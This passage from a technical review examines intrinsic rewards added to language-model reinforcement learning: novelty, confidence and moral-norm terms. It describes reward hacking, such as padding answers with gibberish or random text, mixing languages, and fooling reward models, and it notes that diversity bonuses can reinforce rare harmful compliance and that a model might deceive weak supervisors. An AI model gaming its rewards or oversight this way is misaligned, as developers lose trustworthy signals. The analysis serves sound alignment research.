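ExTra and IMAGINE both add their bonus after computing the advantages from the checker's reward. Suppose all six solutions in a group are correct and their novelty scores are 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.10. Adding the bonus before GRPO normalises the rewards gives advantages of −0.72, −0.72, −0.36, −0.36, 0 and +2.17, so four correct solutions have negative advantages because their novelty is below the group's average. If the bonus is added afterwards with a weight of 1, the advantages equal the novelty scores,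 which are all positive.

Gao and colleagues argue that an exploration reward should never penalise an answer. Adding the reward afterwards only partly prevents this. Raising every advantage by the same amount has no effect on average, because the probabilities must still add up to 1, so the less novel solutions tend to lose probability to the most novel one whether the reward is added before or after. The order does change the size of the effect. The gap between the most and least novel solutions is 2.89 when the reward is added beforehand and 0.08 when it is added afterwards. Adding it afterwards therefore keeps small differences small, and the reward's weight still determines how strongly it affects training.

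Advantages that don't average to zero also make training noisier. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, using a method whose advantages were off-centre for a different reason. When they centred the advantages at zero, the variance of the updates fell by 77% on average for Llama-3.2-3B. A developer could keep most of the benefit of ExTra's approach and avoid most of the added noise by subtracting the group's average novelty without dividing by its spread. ExTra's experiments don't test this version, or one that adds novelty before normalisation, so the case for adding it afterwards rests on the algebra.

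### One attempt or sixteen

Accuracy on one attempt and success within several attempts can move in opposite directions. On a test of two problems, a policy that always solves the first and never solves the second scores 50% whether it gets one attempt per problem or 16. A policy that solves each problem on 40% of attempts scores 40% with one attempt but almost 100% with 16.

In the SuS experiments, accuracy rose from 12.1% to 14.2% when the model had one attempt at each problem, and from 37.1% to 46.8% when it had five. Kashirskiy and Makarov read the larger second gain as evidence of more varied solutions. But they used only 200 test problems, and their baseline is strangely low for a test on which Gao and colleagues' somewhat larger model scored 81%. Their method is also unclear, because the text describes rewarding solutions whose strategy stays stable, while the printed algorithm rewards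 the opposite.

A policy can show a larger gain over many attempts without producing more varied solutions. If getting slightly better at one method raises its chance of solving a hard problem from 5% to 10%, its chance of solving it within 16 attempts rises from 56% to 81%. Hu and colleagues therefore also measured how varied the solutions were. ExTra's solutions were less repetitive than GRPO's and covered a wider range of meanings, so variety probably explains part of the gain.

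The average gain across the six tests depends heavily on a few problems. Over 16 attempts, the average rose by 6.8 points, and 5.0 of those came from ExTra's two largest gains, 20 points on the 2024 AIME and 10 points on the 2025 AIME. Each AIME has 30 problems, so these two gains amount to nine problems. With Nemotron-1.5B, a second small model, the average rose by only 1.0 point on one attempt and 2.6 over 16.

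A developer who cares about success within k attempts can train for it directly, without any intrinsic reward. MaxPO, a method from Takashiro and colleagues, does this by crediting an answer for how much it improves on the best of k − 1 others. With right-or-wrong rewards, a correct answer improves on the others only when all of them fail. For k = 16, the other 15 all fail about 0.003% of the time on a problem the policy solves in half its attempts, and about 46% of the time on one it solves in 5%. Training therefore concentrates on rare successes without measuring how unusual they are. MaxPO did better than GRPO and an entropy-based method on maths tests with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters.

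Hu and colleagues compared ExTra with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant that keeps sampling until a group contains both right and wrong answers. They didn't compare ExTra with direct optimisation of this kind, which would have been a harder test. ExTra solved 73.2% of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 63.6% for DAPO, which used almost three times as many prompts in training.

The gains from CDE, IMAGINE and ExTra also can't be ranked against each other, because the experiments differ in their models, tests and training setups. Yang and colleagues describe the wider literature as fragmented, with papers typically changing one component without relating it to a developer's other choices. They add that it is hard to tell whether two methods differ in substance or only in framing.

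### Agents that repeat themselves

An agent that acts over many turns gets observations from its surroundings, so a novelty reward can use those instead of the agent's own writing. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) subtract 1/40 of the reward for completing the task each time an observation exactly repeats one from earlier in the same episode. New observations earn no bonus.

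The test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cooling a mug and putting it in a coffee machine. An impossible action always produces the message "Nothing happens." The agent gets no penalty for the first such message in an episode, because the message is new. After that, it gets a penalty for every impossible action, even one it hasn't tried before.

Dupty and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO for 100 steps, using the same settings and the same sequence of games. Only one copy received the penalty. They then tested both on the same 128 episodes in familiar rooms and another 128 in new ones:

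| Agent and rooms | Tasks completed, % | Repeated observations, % | Target object found, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, familiar rooms | 39.1 | 59.3 | 76.6 |
| Penalty, familiar rooms | 57.8 | 37.0 | 87.5 |
| No penalty, new rooms | 34.4 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| Penalty, new rooms | 52.3 | 36.6 | 85.9 |

The gain of about 18 points is too large to be luck in the choice of episodes, but there was only one training run per setting, and reinforcement learning runs can differ a lot. The penalty also discourages wasting time, because an agent can avoid further penalties by finishing the task. With only two agents, the experiment can't separate the effect of seeking new observations from the effect of a fixed penalty for every step.

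The weight mattered here too. A penalty of 1/100 made no difference, and a penalty of 1/10 destabilised training. The total penalty per episode may explain why. Without the penalty, 72% of observations in failed episodes were repeats, or about 36 in a 50-step episode. Penalising that many repeats would subtract 0.36 times the success reward at the smallest setting, 0.9 times at the chosen one and 3.6 times at the largest.

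After longer training, the penalised agent completed 94.5% of tasks in new rooms. An agent that Dupty and colleagues trained with GiGPO, a stronger method than plain PPO, completed 82.8%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, they report a success rate of 78.3% for the penalised agent, compared with GiGPO's published 65.0%. Less repetition can't explain much of that difference, because the share of repetitive actions on WebShop was almost the same for both methods, at 41% and 43%.

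Some tricks that work on text novelty don't work on this signal, because the agent can't avoid the penalty by writing strange words. It has to reach a state that produces a different observation. But exact matching would fail if observations contained something that always changes, such as a clock. Dupty and colleagues expect larger models to get stuck in loops less often, which would leave less for the penalty to fix.

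### Rewarding confidence

Confidence is attractive as a reward because it needs no answer key. The formula for the best policy under an entropy bonus shows what such a reward can achieve, since rewarding log π(y) is the same as giving entropy a negative weight. If an answer y earns η log π(y) and nothing else, and η is smaller than the KL coefficient β, the best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β − η))

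With β = 0.05 and η = 0.04, the power is 5. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer to a problem 50% of the time and two wrong answers 30% and 20% of the time. Training raises the probability of the right answer to 92%. If the right answer instead starts at 30%, and the wrong answers at 50% and 20%, training lowers it to 7%. When η reaches β, the most likely answer to each problem gets all the probability.

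Average accuracy on the two problems rises from 40% to about 50%, the score the reference model would have got by always giving its most likely answer. Confidence training can thus raise accuracy without teaching the policy anything new. But success within 16 attempts falls from almost 100% towards 50%, because the policy stops producing the right answer to the second problem.

This calculation also suggests how gains could turn into collapse. Without a KL penalty, any answer earns the maximum confidence reward if the policy always gives it. Training usually begins by strengthening the answers the policy already favours, many of which are right, but nothing stops it from later strengthening wrong ones. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a policy that answers "0" to every maths problem and so always matches the majority vote among its own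 answers. In the runs in *Two is better than one* that normalised only the sum of several internal rewards, accuracy drifted down after an early peak.

An external reward makes the right answer the best choice again, but it doesn't guarantee that training gets there. Suppose a problem has one right and one wrong answer, a correct answer earns 1, and there is no KL penalty. Training raises the probability p of the right answer only if

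p > 1 / (1 + e^(1/η))

The threshold success rate is 0.7% when the confidence weight η is 0.2, and 27% when η is 1. Below the threshold, the reward for being confident outweighs the reward for being right. A checker therefore protects against collapse when η is small and the policy already succeeds often enough.

Confidence can also become less informative during training. Dai and colleagues found that the policy's confidence gradually lost its connection with correctness under ordinary GRPO, even though a checker scored every answer. They call this calibration collapse, and their surprisal bonus reduced it. It therefore makes sense that DACE rewards certainty only on easy problems, where the model's most probable answer is usually right. But this requires a measure of difficulty, such as the share of attempts that pass a checker, and computing that share still requires an answer key.

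Zhang and colleagues try to get a more reliable signal from the steps of a solution. Their method, CoVo, samples several solutions to a problem and collects their final answers. After each step of a solution, it calculates the probability the policy assigns to each of those answers. Consistency is the share of steps at which the solution's own final answer is the most likely. Volatility is how late in the solution a different answer was still the most likely. In correct solutions, the final answer tended to become the most likely early and remain so.

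CoVo represents each solution as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility. It then averages the arrows of all solutions with the same final answer, and the length of the average is their reward. The printed formula doesn't always match Zhang and colleagues' claim that this reward rises with consistency and falls with volatility. A solution with a unique answer gets its consistency as its reward, whatever its volatility. When several solutions share an answer, the formula rewards them for having similar volatility, even if it is high. For example, two such solutions that both have a consistency of 0.5 and a volatility of 0.9 each earn 0.5. If the volatility of one falls to 0.5, the arrows point in different directions and the reward drops to 0.49.

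CoVo also adds a curiosity reward for steps to which the policy assigned low probability, with a correction to stop a few very rare tokens from dominating. This reward works against CoVo's other reward but doesn't cancel it, because it applies to the reasoning steps rather than the final answer. Zhang and colleagues include curiosity because CoVo learns by comparing different answers, which it can't do once the policy always gives the same one.

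CoVo scored close to methods that trained with an answer key, though it didn't use one. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 47.0% before training, 51.2% with CoVo and 51.8% with GRPO, which used an answer key. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct went from 63.6% to 68.2% with CoVo and 67.4% with GRPO. A simpler method that rewards the majority answer reached 67.8%, only two problems behind CoVo. These differences are too small to show that CoVo's added complexity helps, and GRPO gained less than five points, so there was little room for the methods to differ.

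## Can the intrinsic term carry values?

Novelty and confidence rewards don't depend on whether an answer is honest or fair, so some researchers compute the intrinsic term from a moral norm instead. A developer writes the norm as a formula that anyone can read, whereas preference training leaves its values implicit in thousands of comparisons.

### A moral reward in the prisoner's dilemma

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model, to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. The prompt used "action1" and "action2" for the moves, listed the payoffs and both players' previous moves, and left out the game's name.

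The team trained separate copies of the model on four rewards. In the formulas, p is the agent's payoff in the round, q is the opponent's payoff, and v is 1 if the agent defects against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Game | p |
| Deontological (judges acts by a rule) | −3v |
| Utilitarian (judges acts by total welfare) | p + q |
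| Game + deontological | p − 3v |

All four also gave −6 for a reply that wasn't a legal move. If the opponent cooperated in the previous round, the possible rewards in the current one are:

| Agent's move, opponent's move | Game | Deontological | Utilitarian | Game + deontological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
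| Defect, defect | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 |

In any round, defecting earns the agent one more point than cooperating, so a penalty above 1 makes cooperation the better reply to an opponent who has just cooperated. If the opponent has just defected, the penalty doesn't apply and defecting still earns more. Taken one round at a time, the sum of points and penalty therefore favours tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move.

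In the main experiments, the agents trained with PPO for 1,000 episodes against an opponent that played tit-for-tat. The agent with the game reward learned to defect nearly every time. Against this opponent, steady cooperation earns 3 points a round and steady defection earns 1, so the agent seems to have learned mainly from immediate payoffs. The deontological agent almost never broke its rule, and the utilitarian agent learned to cooperate. The agent with the combined reward cooperated and defected about equally often but avoided defecting against cooperators, which fits the table. In another experiment, Tennant and colleagues replaced the game reward with a moral one halfway through training, and the agents partly unlearned their selfish strategy.

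The extrinsic term in this sum is a payoff fixed by the rules of a game, not a learned preference reward, so it contains no reward-model errors and there are no raters who might disagree with the norm. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, argue for combining moral rewards with learned reward models, so that a model can adapt to its users while keeping a transparent foundation of stated values. They present this as a position, not an experimental result.

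### Did the agents learn the norm?

Tennant and colleagues tested the trained agents on the original game and four others, with new labels for the moves and an opponent that played at random. The deontological agents almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the five games. The utilitarian agents nearly always cooperated, even in a game where mutual defection gives the players 8 points in total and mutual cooperation gives them 2. They had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise total welfare. They could not have learned the difference from the training game, because cooperating in it raises the total by 2 points whatever the opponent does.

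An agent that always cooperates is also open to exploitation. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes, citing earlier studies, that ethical constraints carry this risk. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates with a constant defector gets 0 points a round while the defector gets 4. The utilitarian reward for that outcome is 4, twice what it would be if the agent defected too, so training gives the agent no incentive to resist.

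Other tests suggest that the agents had partly learned to choose particular labels. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the selfish agent appeared very moral and the moral agents appeared worse, because the agents kept choosing the labels they had learned. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect, even with new labels. A fixed preference for one label doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour, since the deontological agents mostly defected after an opponent's defection. When a prompt described cleaning a shared flat and gave no numerical payoffs, the agents' choices were closer to random, though the moral agents still leaned towards cooperation.

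Dupty and colleagues say this work shapes norms without engineering rewards for each task. But Tennant and colleagues list the need to specify rewards for a particular environment as a limitation. The utilitarian formula also requires knowing, or reliably estimating, both players' payoffs.

Some evidence suggests that moral training works on written dilemmas. *MoralReason* (2025) used GRPO to train models towards one ethical framework at a time. On dilemmas unlike those in training, the utilitarian model's alignment score rose from about 0.21 to 0.96, and the deontological model's from about 0.21 to 0.66. Virtue ethics proved harder to teach. A norm can also be taught without a moral reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes calculating the best choices under a moral utility function and fine-tuning GPT-4o to imitate them.

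### Motives that hold without supervision

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, have a more ambitious role in mind for intrinsic motivation. They want it to keep AI systems safe when people can no longer supervise them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can't reliably judge the work of a system far more capable than they are, so human feedback stops being a good training signal.
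2. Using weaker AI systems as supervisors doesn't solve this, because a stronger system may deceive them or have no motive to keep learning from them.
3. A system that follows outside rules without understanding their purpose will fail in situations that nobody anticipated.
4. Morality in mammals grew out of care for offspring and social instincts. It requires self-awareness, the ability to infer what others think, and empathy with what they feel.
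5. An AI system with these capacities would have its own motive to avoid harm, even without supervision.
6. Developers should build them in while they can still control the system, so that they last as it becomes more capable.

Zeng and colleagues want to keep outside oversight for setting limits that the system must never cross, correcting its mistakes and deciding what takes priority when values conflict. They also acknowledge that a system could use its understanding of other minds to deceive people. In the longer term, they want humans and AI systems to shape their shared values together.

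The parts of this argument that have had some testing in language models are about oversight and deception. Zeng and colleagues cite an experiment in which supervision from a GPT-2-level model recovered much of GPT-4's capability, and another in which language models induced false beliefs in other agents. For empathy, they cite two studies of agents that put others' interests first in dilemmas. Their paper contains no experiment and gives no formula for an empathy reward that a developer could use as I.

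The argument depends most on its fifth and sixth steps, which have the least support. Even if empathy produced morality in mammals, a network that can model other people's feelings wouldn't necessarily care about them. And an agent's altruistic behavior in a small simulation is weak evidence that the motive would survive a large increase in capability.

### Is any training reward internal?

The main objection to both proposals is that a training reward is external to the network, even if it is called intrinsic. Developers choose the norm, compute the reward outside the network and use it to adjust the network's weights through gradient descent. When training ends, the reward is no longer computed and only the weights remain.

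*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "intrinsic" loosely, as the Motif paper does. It applies the label to rewards for putting reasoning and answers in the right format, and hardly anyone would call those rewards a model's own values.

According to this objection, whether a model holds a value depends on how its behaviour generalises. A policy that spares cooperators can earn the same rewards in training as one that picks the right label. We can tell which one the model learned only by changing the situation, for example by swapping the labels. The same test applies to Zeng and colleagues' proposal, because training that produces empathetic behaviour under supervision could have produced a policy that behaves well only when supervised.

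The best reply is that human motives have an external origin too. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, look for the origin of rewards in evolution, which over many generations shapes the reward system an animal learns from during its lifetime. People don't choose to enjoy sweet food or company, but we still regard these motives as their own. So a developer's choice of reward doesn't prevent the model from coming to hold the value behind that reward.

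This reply removes one reason for doubting that a model can hold a value, but it doesn't show that any model does. An animal also differs from a language model in that it keeps its reward system for life and goes on learning from it. In ordinary use, the model has no moral reward correcting its behaviour, so it must rely on whatever training left in its weights.

The evolutionary comparison suggests that a developer could choose a moral reward by the behaviour it produces across many situations, rather than by how well its formula states the norm. Singh, Lewis and Barto showed that an agent can do better at a task when it learns from a reward other than the task's own. Judged by behaviour, the narrow rule about cooperators did better than the utilitarian formula in Tennant and colleagues' tests, although the formula expresses a more general principle.

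### Could the preference reward weaken the value?

Even if a model can acquire a value from a moral reward, adding a preference reward might weaken that value. This concern comes from the overjustification effect, a finding in psychology that people lose interest in an activity after receiving a reward for it.

Psychology Notes HQ's *The Overjustification Effect* describes an experiment Deci published in 1971, in which students worked on puzzles and some were paid in the second session. When the experimenter later left the room, the paid students spent less time on the puzzles than those who had never been paid. In 1973, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett reported a similar loss of interest among nursery-school children who liked drawing and had expected a reward for it.

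Researchers still disagree about how general the overjustification effect is. A later meta-analysis by Deci, Koestner and Ryan found no harm to children's motivation from praise or unexpected tangible rewards, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. *Overjustification Effect* (Main, 2024) calls the reduction in interest "possible".

The explanation is disputed too. One account is that people infer their motives from their circumstances, so someone paid for solving puzzles concludes that they do it for the money. If so, the most effective rewards should do the most damage, but Williams reports in *Reinforcement, behaviour constraint, and the overjustification effect* that a review of the experiments suggests the opposite.

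A summed reward has no equivalent of this inference. Adding R doesn't change the value of I. If I is fixed, removing R and training to the new optimum changes the formula for the best policy from π_ref exp((R + ηI)/β) to π_ref exp(ηI/β), as if R had never been there.

Before training reaches an optimum, GRPO's normalisation can still reduce the influence of a moral reward when preference rewards vary widely, as it does with a novelty bonus. This effect disappears if the developer removes the preference reward.

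A closer parallel arises when both rewards favour the same behaviour. If the preference reward has already stopped the policy from breaking the rule, every answer gets the same moral reward, so the moral term has no effect on the advantages. The policy may then have learned to avoid what raters dislike rather than what the rule forbids, and the difference would show only in cases where those are not the same. Here the preference reward prevents the model from learning a value, whereas in people the reward appears to weaken an interest they already have.

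Experiments on prompts offer a looser parallel. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that when a training prompt asks for a trait, the model shows less of that trait once the prompt is removed. Similarly, people who are paid for an activity may attribute doing it to the payment rather than to their own interest. But *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that fixed, arbitrary prompts can also keep a trait from appearing under other prompts, so the model may be associating the trait with the training prompt. The inoculation experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, so there was no reward to add or remove.

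Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, address payment more directly but don't test the effect. They told five models that completing a task would earn them $1,000. The models reported higher motivation and chose the task more often, while incentives of this kind had mixed effects on performance. The researchers didn't train the models on any reward or check what happened after withdrawing the offer.

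For a direct test, researchers could train one model on a moral reward alone, then add a preference reward for the same behaviour and later remove it. They would train a second model on only the moral reward for the same number of steps. If the first model then followed the norm less often than the second in new situations, the preference reward would have done lasting harm. Tennant and colleagues switched from game payoffs to moral rewards, which is the opposite order, so their experiment can't be used to test for this effect.

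## How can the combined reward be exploited?

A policy can exploit a preference reward or an intrinsic reward separately, but adding the two creates a further risk because one reward can lead the policy to the other's errors. For example, a novelty bonus moves the policy towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the reward model's scores are least reliable on those answers.

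### When a higher score means a worse answer

Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score rises while real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models from the GPT-3 family. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they treated the scores of one large reward model, the gold model, as the true quality of an answer. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with the gold model and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90% of those comparisons. They then trained policies to increase a proxy's score.

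As a policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, roughly following

gold score = d (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, quality peaks at a KL of 20 and is back at its starting level by a KL of 148. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so quality held up for longer. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers outside the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

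The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the same pattern has since appeared across training methods and model sizes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how the pattern depends on the amount of preference data. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but proportional growth fitted badly.

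According to Aouad and colleagues' theory, the distance a policy can safely drift, measured in KL, grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons allow only about 2.3 more units of KL. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and they used no human preferences, so the exact rule may not hold in ordinary RLHF.

### Where novelty leads the policy

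*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a learned reward that is accurate on the original comparisons may be inaccurate on the answers that training produces. All preference training shifts answers away from those in the comparisons to some extent, and a novelty bonus directly rewards that shift.

A formula from Gao and colleagues shows why this matters. If true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, with the error averaging zero, an answer that scores s above average has an expected true quality of

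s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

above average. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, and the error has a variance of 0.25 on familiar answers and 4 on unfamiliar ones. An answer that scores 2 above average is then really 1.6 better if it is familiar and 0.4 better if it isn't. The summed reward gives both answers the same R and adds a bonus to the unfamiliar one.

Aouad and colleagues' theory contains a more extreme case, in which the quality of each answer is independent of every other answer's, so comparisons give no information about answers they don't include. An uncompared answer is then of average quality in expectation, and increasing the KL divergence to reach it brings no expected gain. Real reward models generalise, so this is a pessimistic limit.

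Reward models can fail badly on unfamiliar text. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to find answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored low. They attacked three leading reward models this way. Human judges found the high-scoring answer worse than an ordinary, lower-scoring one in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model attacked. Some of the high-scoring answers contained gibberish.

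The attack resembles a gated bonus for uncertainty, because the policy was rewarded for the gap between the two models' scores only when the target model's score passed a threshold. In a controlled test with a gold model, the full method got an above-average score for a very poor answer 93% of the time. The rate was 16% when the two models' scores had equal weight, which is closer to an ordinary disagreement bonus. It was 3% for a policy that simply overoptimised the target model. A developer who rewards disagreement between reward models may therefore be running a weaker version of this attack, even with a gate.

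Bukharin and colleagues wanted such failures so they could correct them. They added about 1,000 of the answers to the reward model's training data as rejected examples, and later RLHF runs kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before.

None of these experiments measured reward-model error with and without a novelty bonus, so the interaction is an inference. A bonus could also reduce exploitation, because a policy that spreads its probability over many familiar answers depends less on the reward model's error about any one of them. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generation models, describes lost diversity as a consequence of reward hacking. The bonus's effect on exploitation should therefore depend on whether the extra variety comes from answers that the reward model can judge.

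### How far does the KL penalty help?

The KL penalty, the usual remedy, limits this drift, but Gao and colleagues found that it affected quality much as stopping training early does. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, and a penalty didn't improve the score at a given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

The penalty is also averaged over answers, so rare bad answers may add little to it. Suppose a policy gives a strange answer 1% of the time and the reference model gives it once in a million attempts. If the other answers keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence is only about 0.08. At β = 0.05, the average penalty is about 0.004 reward points.

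Some novelty bonuses also cancel part of the penalty. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) rewards correct solutions that contain tokens a frozen reference model finds surprising. Consider a simpler bonus of the same kind, I = −log π_ref(y), for a whole answer. Splitting the KL penalty into its two parts, as before, turns the objective into

E[R + (β − η) log π_ref(y)] + β H(π)

The pull towards the reference model now has weight β − η instead of β. With β = 0.05 and η = 0.04, the best policy is proportional to π_ref^0.2 × exp(R/β). If one answer is 1,000 times as likely as another under the reference model, that difference contributes a factor of only about 4 to their odds under the best policy. When η exceeds β, the policy earns more reward by moving away from the reference model. Other novelty bonuses don't cancel the penalty so exactly, but a developer who adds one and leaves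 β unchanged should expect more drift.

### Cheap ways to earn the bonus

Yang and colleagues note that each added reward term gives the policy something new to exploit. The policy may also learn to earn the bonus before it learns the task. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) explains that varied answers are much easier to produce than correct ones, especially on hard problems. In theory, the paper's bonus does not change which policy is best, but the paper warns that the policy may neglect correctness during training.

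The simplest way for a model to earn a novelty bonus is to produce rare or incoherent tokens. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* caps the bonus so that a single absurd word can't earn an unlimited reward, and Zhang and colleagues correct for very rare tokens in CoVo for the same reason. Nonsense can still earn some reward under either defence. The first paper also gives the bonus only for correct answers, and reports that combining this condition with the cap prevented reward hacking.

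A model can exploit a reward given only for correct answers if only the final result is checked. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model trained on school maths problems learned to give the correct answer and then add random text, which made its responses more diverse. When the researchers tried multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the prompt, the model added text superficially related to the prompt.

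They found that this problem disappeared with a reward model, because it scores the whole response. But this protection depends on which reward model is used. One model that Bukharin and colleagues attacked gave high scores to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and such a text could earn both the intrinsic reward and the preference reward.

Longer answers give the policy more tokens on which to collect a bonus and more room to differ from other answers. The MoDA method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) subtracts a penalty for excessive length, but this may leave other ways to exploit the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a length correction in DPO-style training didn't reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

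Switching language can make the same content look new if the embedding network places translations far apart. MoDA penalises answers in the wrong language. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that without this penalty, quality fell in some cases because the model learned to mix languages.

Any measure based on words gives a bonus for rewording the same idea. Using embeddings partly prevents this, and they did better than word sequences in the ExTra experiments on maths. Averaging the distances between answers can also reward duplicates. If five answers are identical and a sixth is at a distance of 0.5 from them, averaging gives each of the five copies a reward of 0.1. MoDA uses the distance to the nearest other answer, so the copies earn nothing.

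*MoDA* also gates its diversity reward on quality, and compares this with a plain weighted sum. At a diversity weight of 1, the sum increased variety only modestly. At 10 and 100, variety rose a lot, but scores on general tests fell when the model was asked for varied answers. The full method did better than any of these sums, but it includes several safeguards, so a gate alone might not do as well. *GARDO* multiplies an image's advantage by a measure of its diversity instead of adding the rewards, so that neither signal overwhelms the other.

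### What the total hides

A developer who watches only the total reward can miss all of these failures. The training log below is made up and uses η = 0.1 and a KL coefficient of 0.02. The last column shows how often an independent judge prefers the policy's answers to the starting model's.

| Step | R | I | KL | Total | Judge prefers policy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2 | 0 | 1.20 | 50 |
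| 500 | 1.40 | 4 | 10 | 1.60 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 6 | 20 | 1.70 | 57 |
| 1,500 | 1.20 | 12 | 30 | 1.80 | 46 |
| 2,000 | 1.20 | 7 | 30 | 1.30 | 46 |

The total reward rises until step 1,500, but the answers are best at step 500. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the preference reward R rises while the judge's ratings fall. This is ordinary overoptimisation, and logging R separately wouldn't reveal it. Between steps 1,000 and 1,500, R falls, which a separate log would show immediately, but the bonus rises by more.

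The 0.5 drop in total reward in the last row is a false alarm. The policy hasn't changed since step 1,500, but the bonus has shrunk because the novelty predictor has learned to recognise the policy's answers. With PPO, if the critic's value estimates still include the old bonus, an answer of unchanged quality gets a negative advantage until the estimates adjust, and by then the bonus may have changed again. GRPO avoids this problem because it compares answers scored at the same time. Whitening hides the shrinkage, but it doesn't stop changes in which answers score highest.

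*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* measures surprise with a frozen model, so a given text always has the same raw novelty. But because this novelty doesn't decline with repetition, the policy can keep earning the bonus with the same unusual answer, and the bonus keeps counteracting the pull toward the reference model.

### When variety is unwanted

When a prompt has only one right answer, a bonus for giving a different answer rewards mistakes. *Forty Shades of Blue* gives the example of Albert Einstein's birthday. MoDA makes variety optional to avoid this problem. During training, a short instruction assigns the model one of six numbered roles, and each role's answer earns a reward for differing from the others. Leaving out the instruction is supposed to restore ordinary behaviour.

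The researchers tested this ordinary mode on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answering directly | 22.2 | 57.9 | 82 | 81 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 64.9 | 67.2 | 94 | 93 |
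| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4 | 54.7 | 16 | 30 |
| GLM-4-9B | 44.8 | 34.5 | 35 | 83 |

Truthfulness fell clearly in only one of the four cases, but the large gains are suspicious. Random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score 25%, so Llama's 16% probably reflects wrongly formatted answers rather than missing knowledge. Training may have taught some models to use the accepted format, which could hide a small loss of accuracy.

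These scores also provide little evidence about factual answers when variety is switched on. The paper's example is a request for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. MoDA's six roles gave six different titles, including *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus* and *The Night Tiger*. The list is more varied, but some of its titles seem weaker answers, and three begin with "The Night".

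Refusals of harmful requests are a harder case, because a safe model should refuse consistently. If seven of eight sampled answers refuse and one complies, the compliant answer is the most novel. Training reinforces it unless the reward model penalises it enough to outweigh the bonus. Even a low rate of compliance matters when someone can try repeatedly, since a model that refuses 99% of the time has about a 15% chance of complying at least once in 16 attempts.

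A quality gate may not solve this. MoDA sets its threshold for each prompt from five answers by the starting model:

threshold = lowest score + α (highest score − average score)

Suppose four of the five answers refuse and score 2, and one complies and scores −1. The average is 1.4, so with α = 1 the threshold is −0.4. An answer that partly complies and scores 0 passes the gate and earns a diversity bonus. The gate is therefore weakest on prompts where the starting model occasionally misbehaves.

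None of the 11 tests in *Forty Shades of Blue* measures refusals, so its results don't show whether diversity training makes a model less safe. A developer could avoid the risk by withholding the bonus on harmful and factual prompts, but would need a reliable way to identify those prompts.

### A fair test

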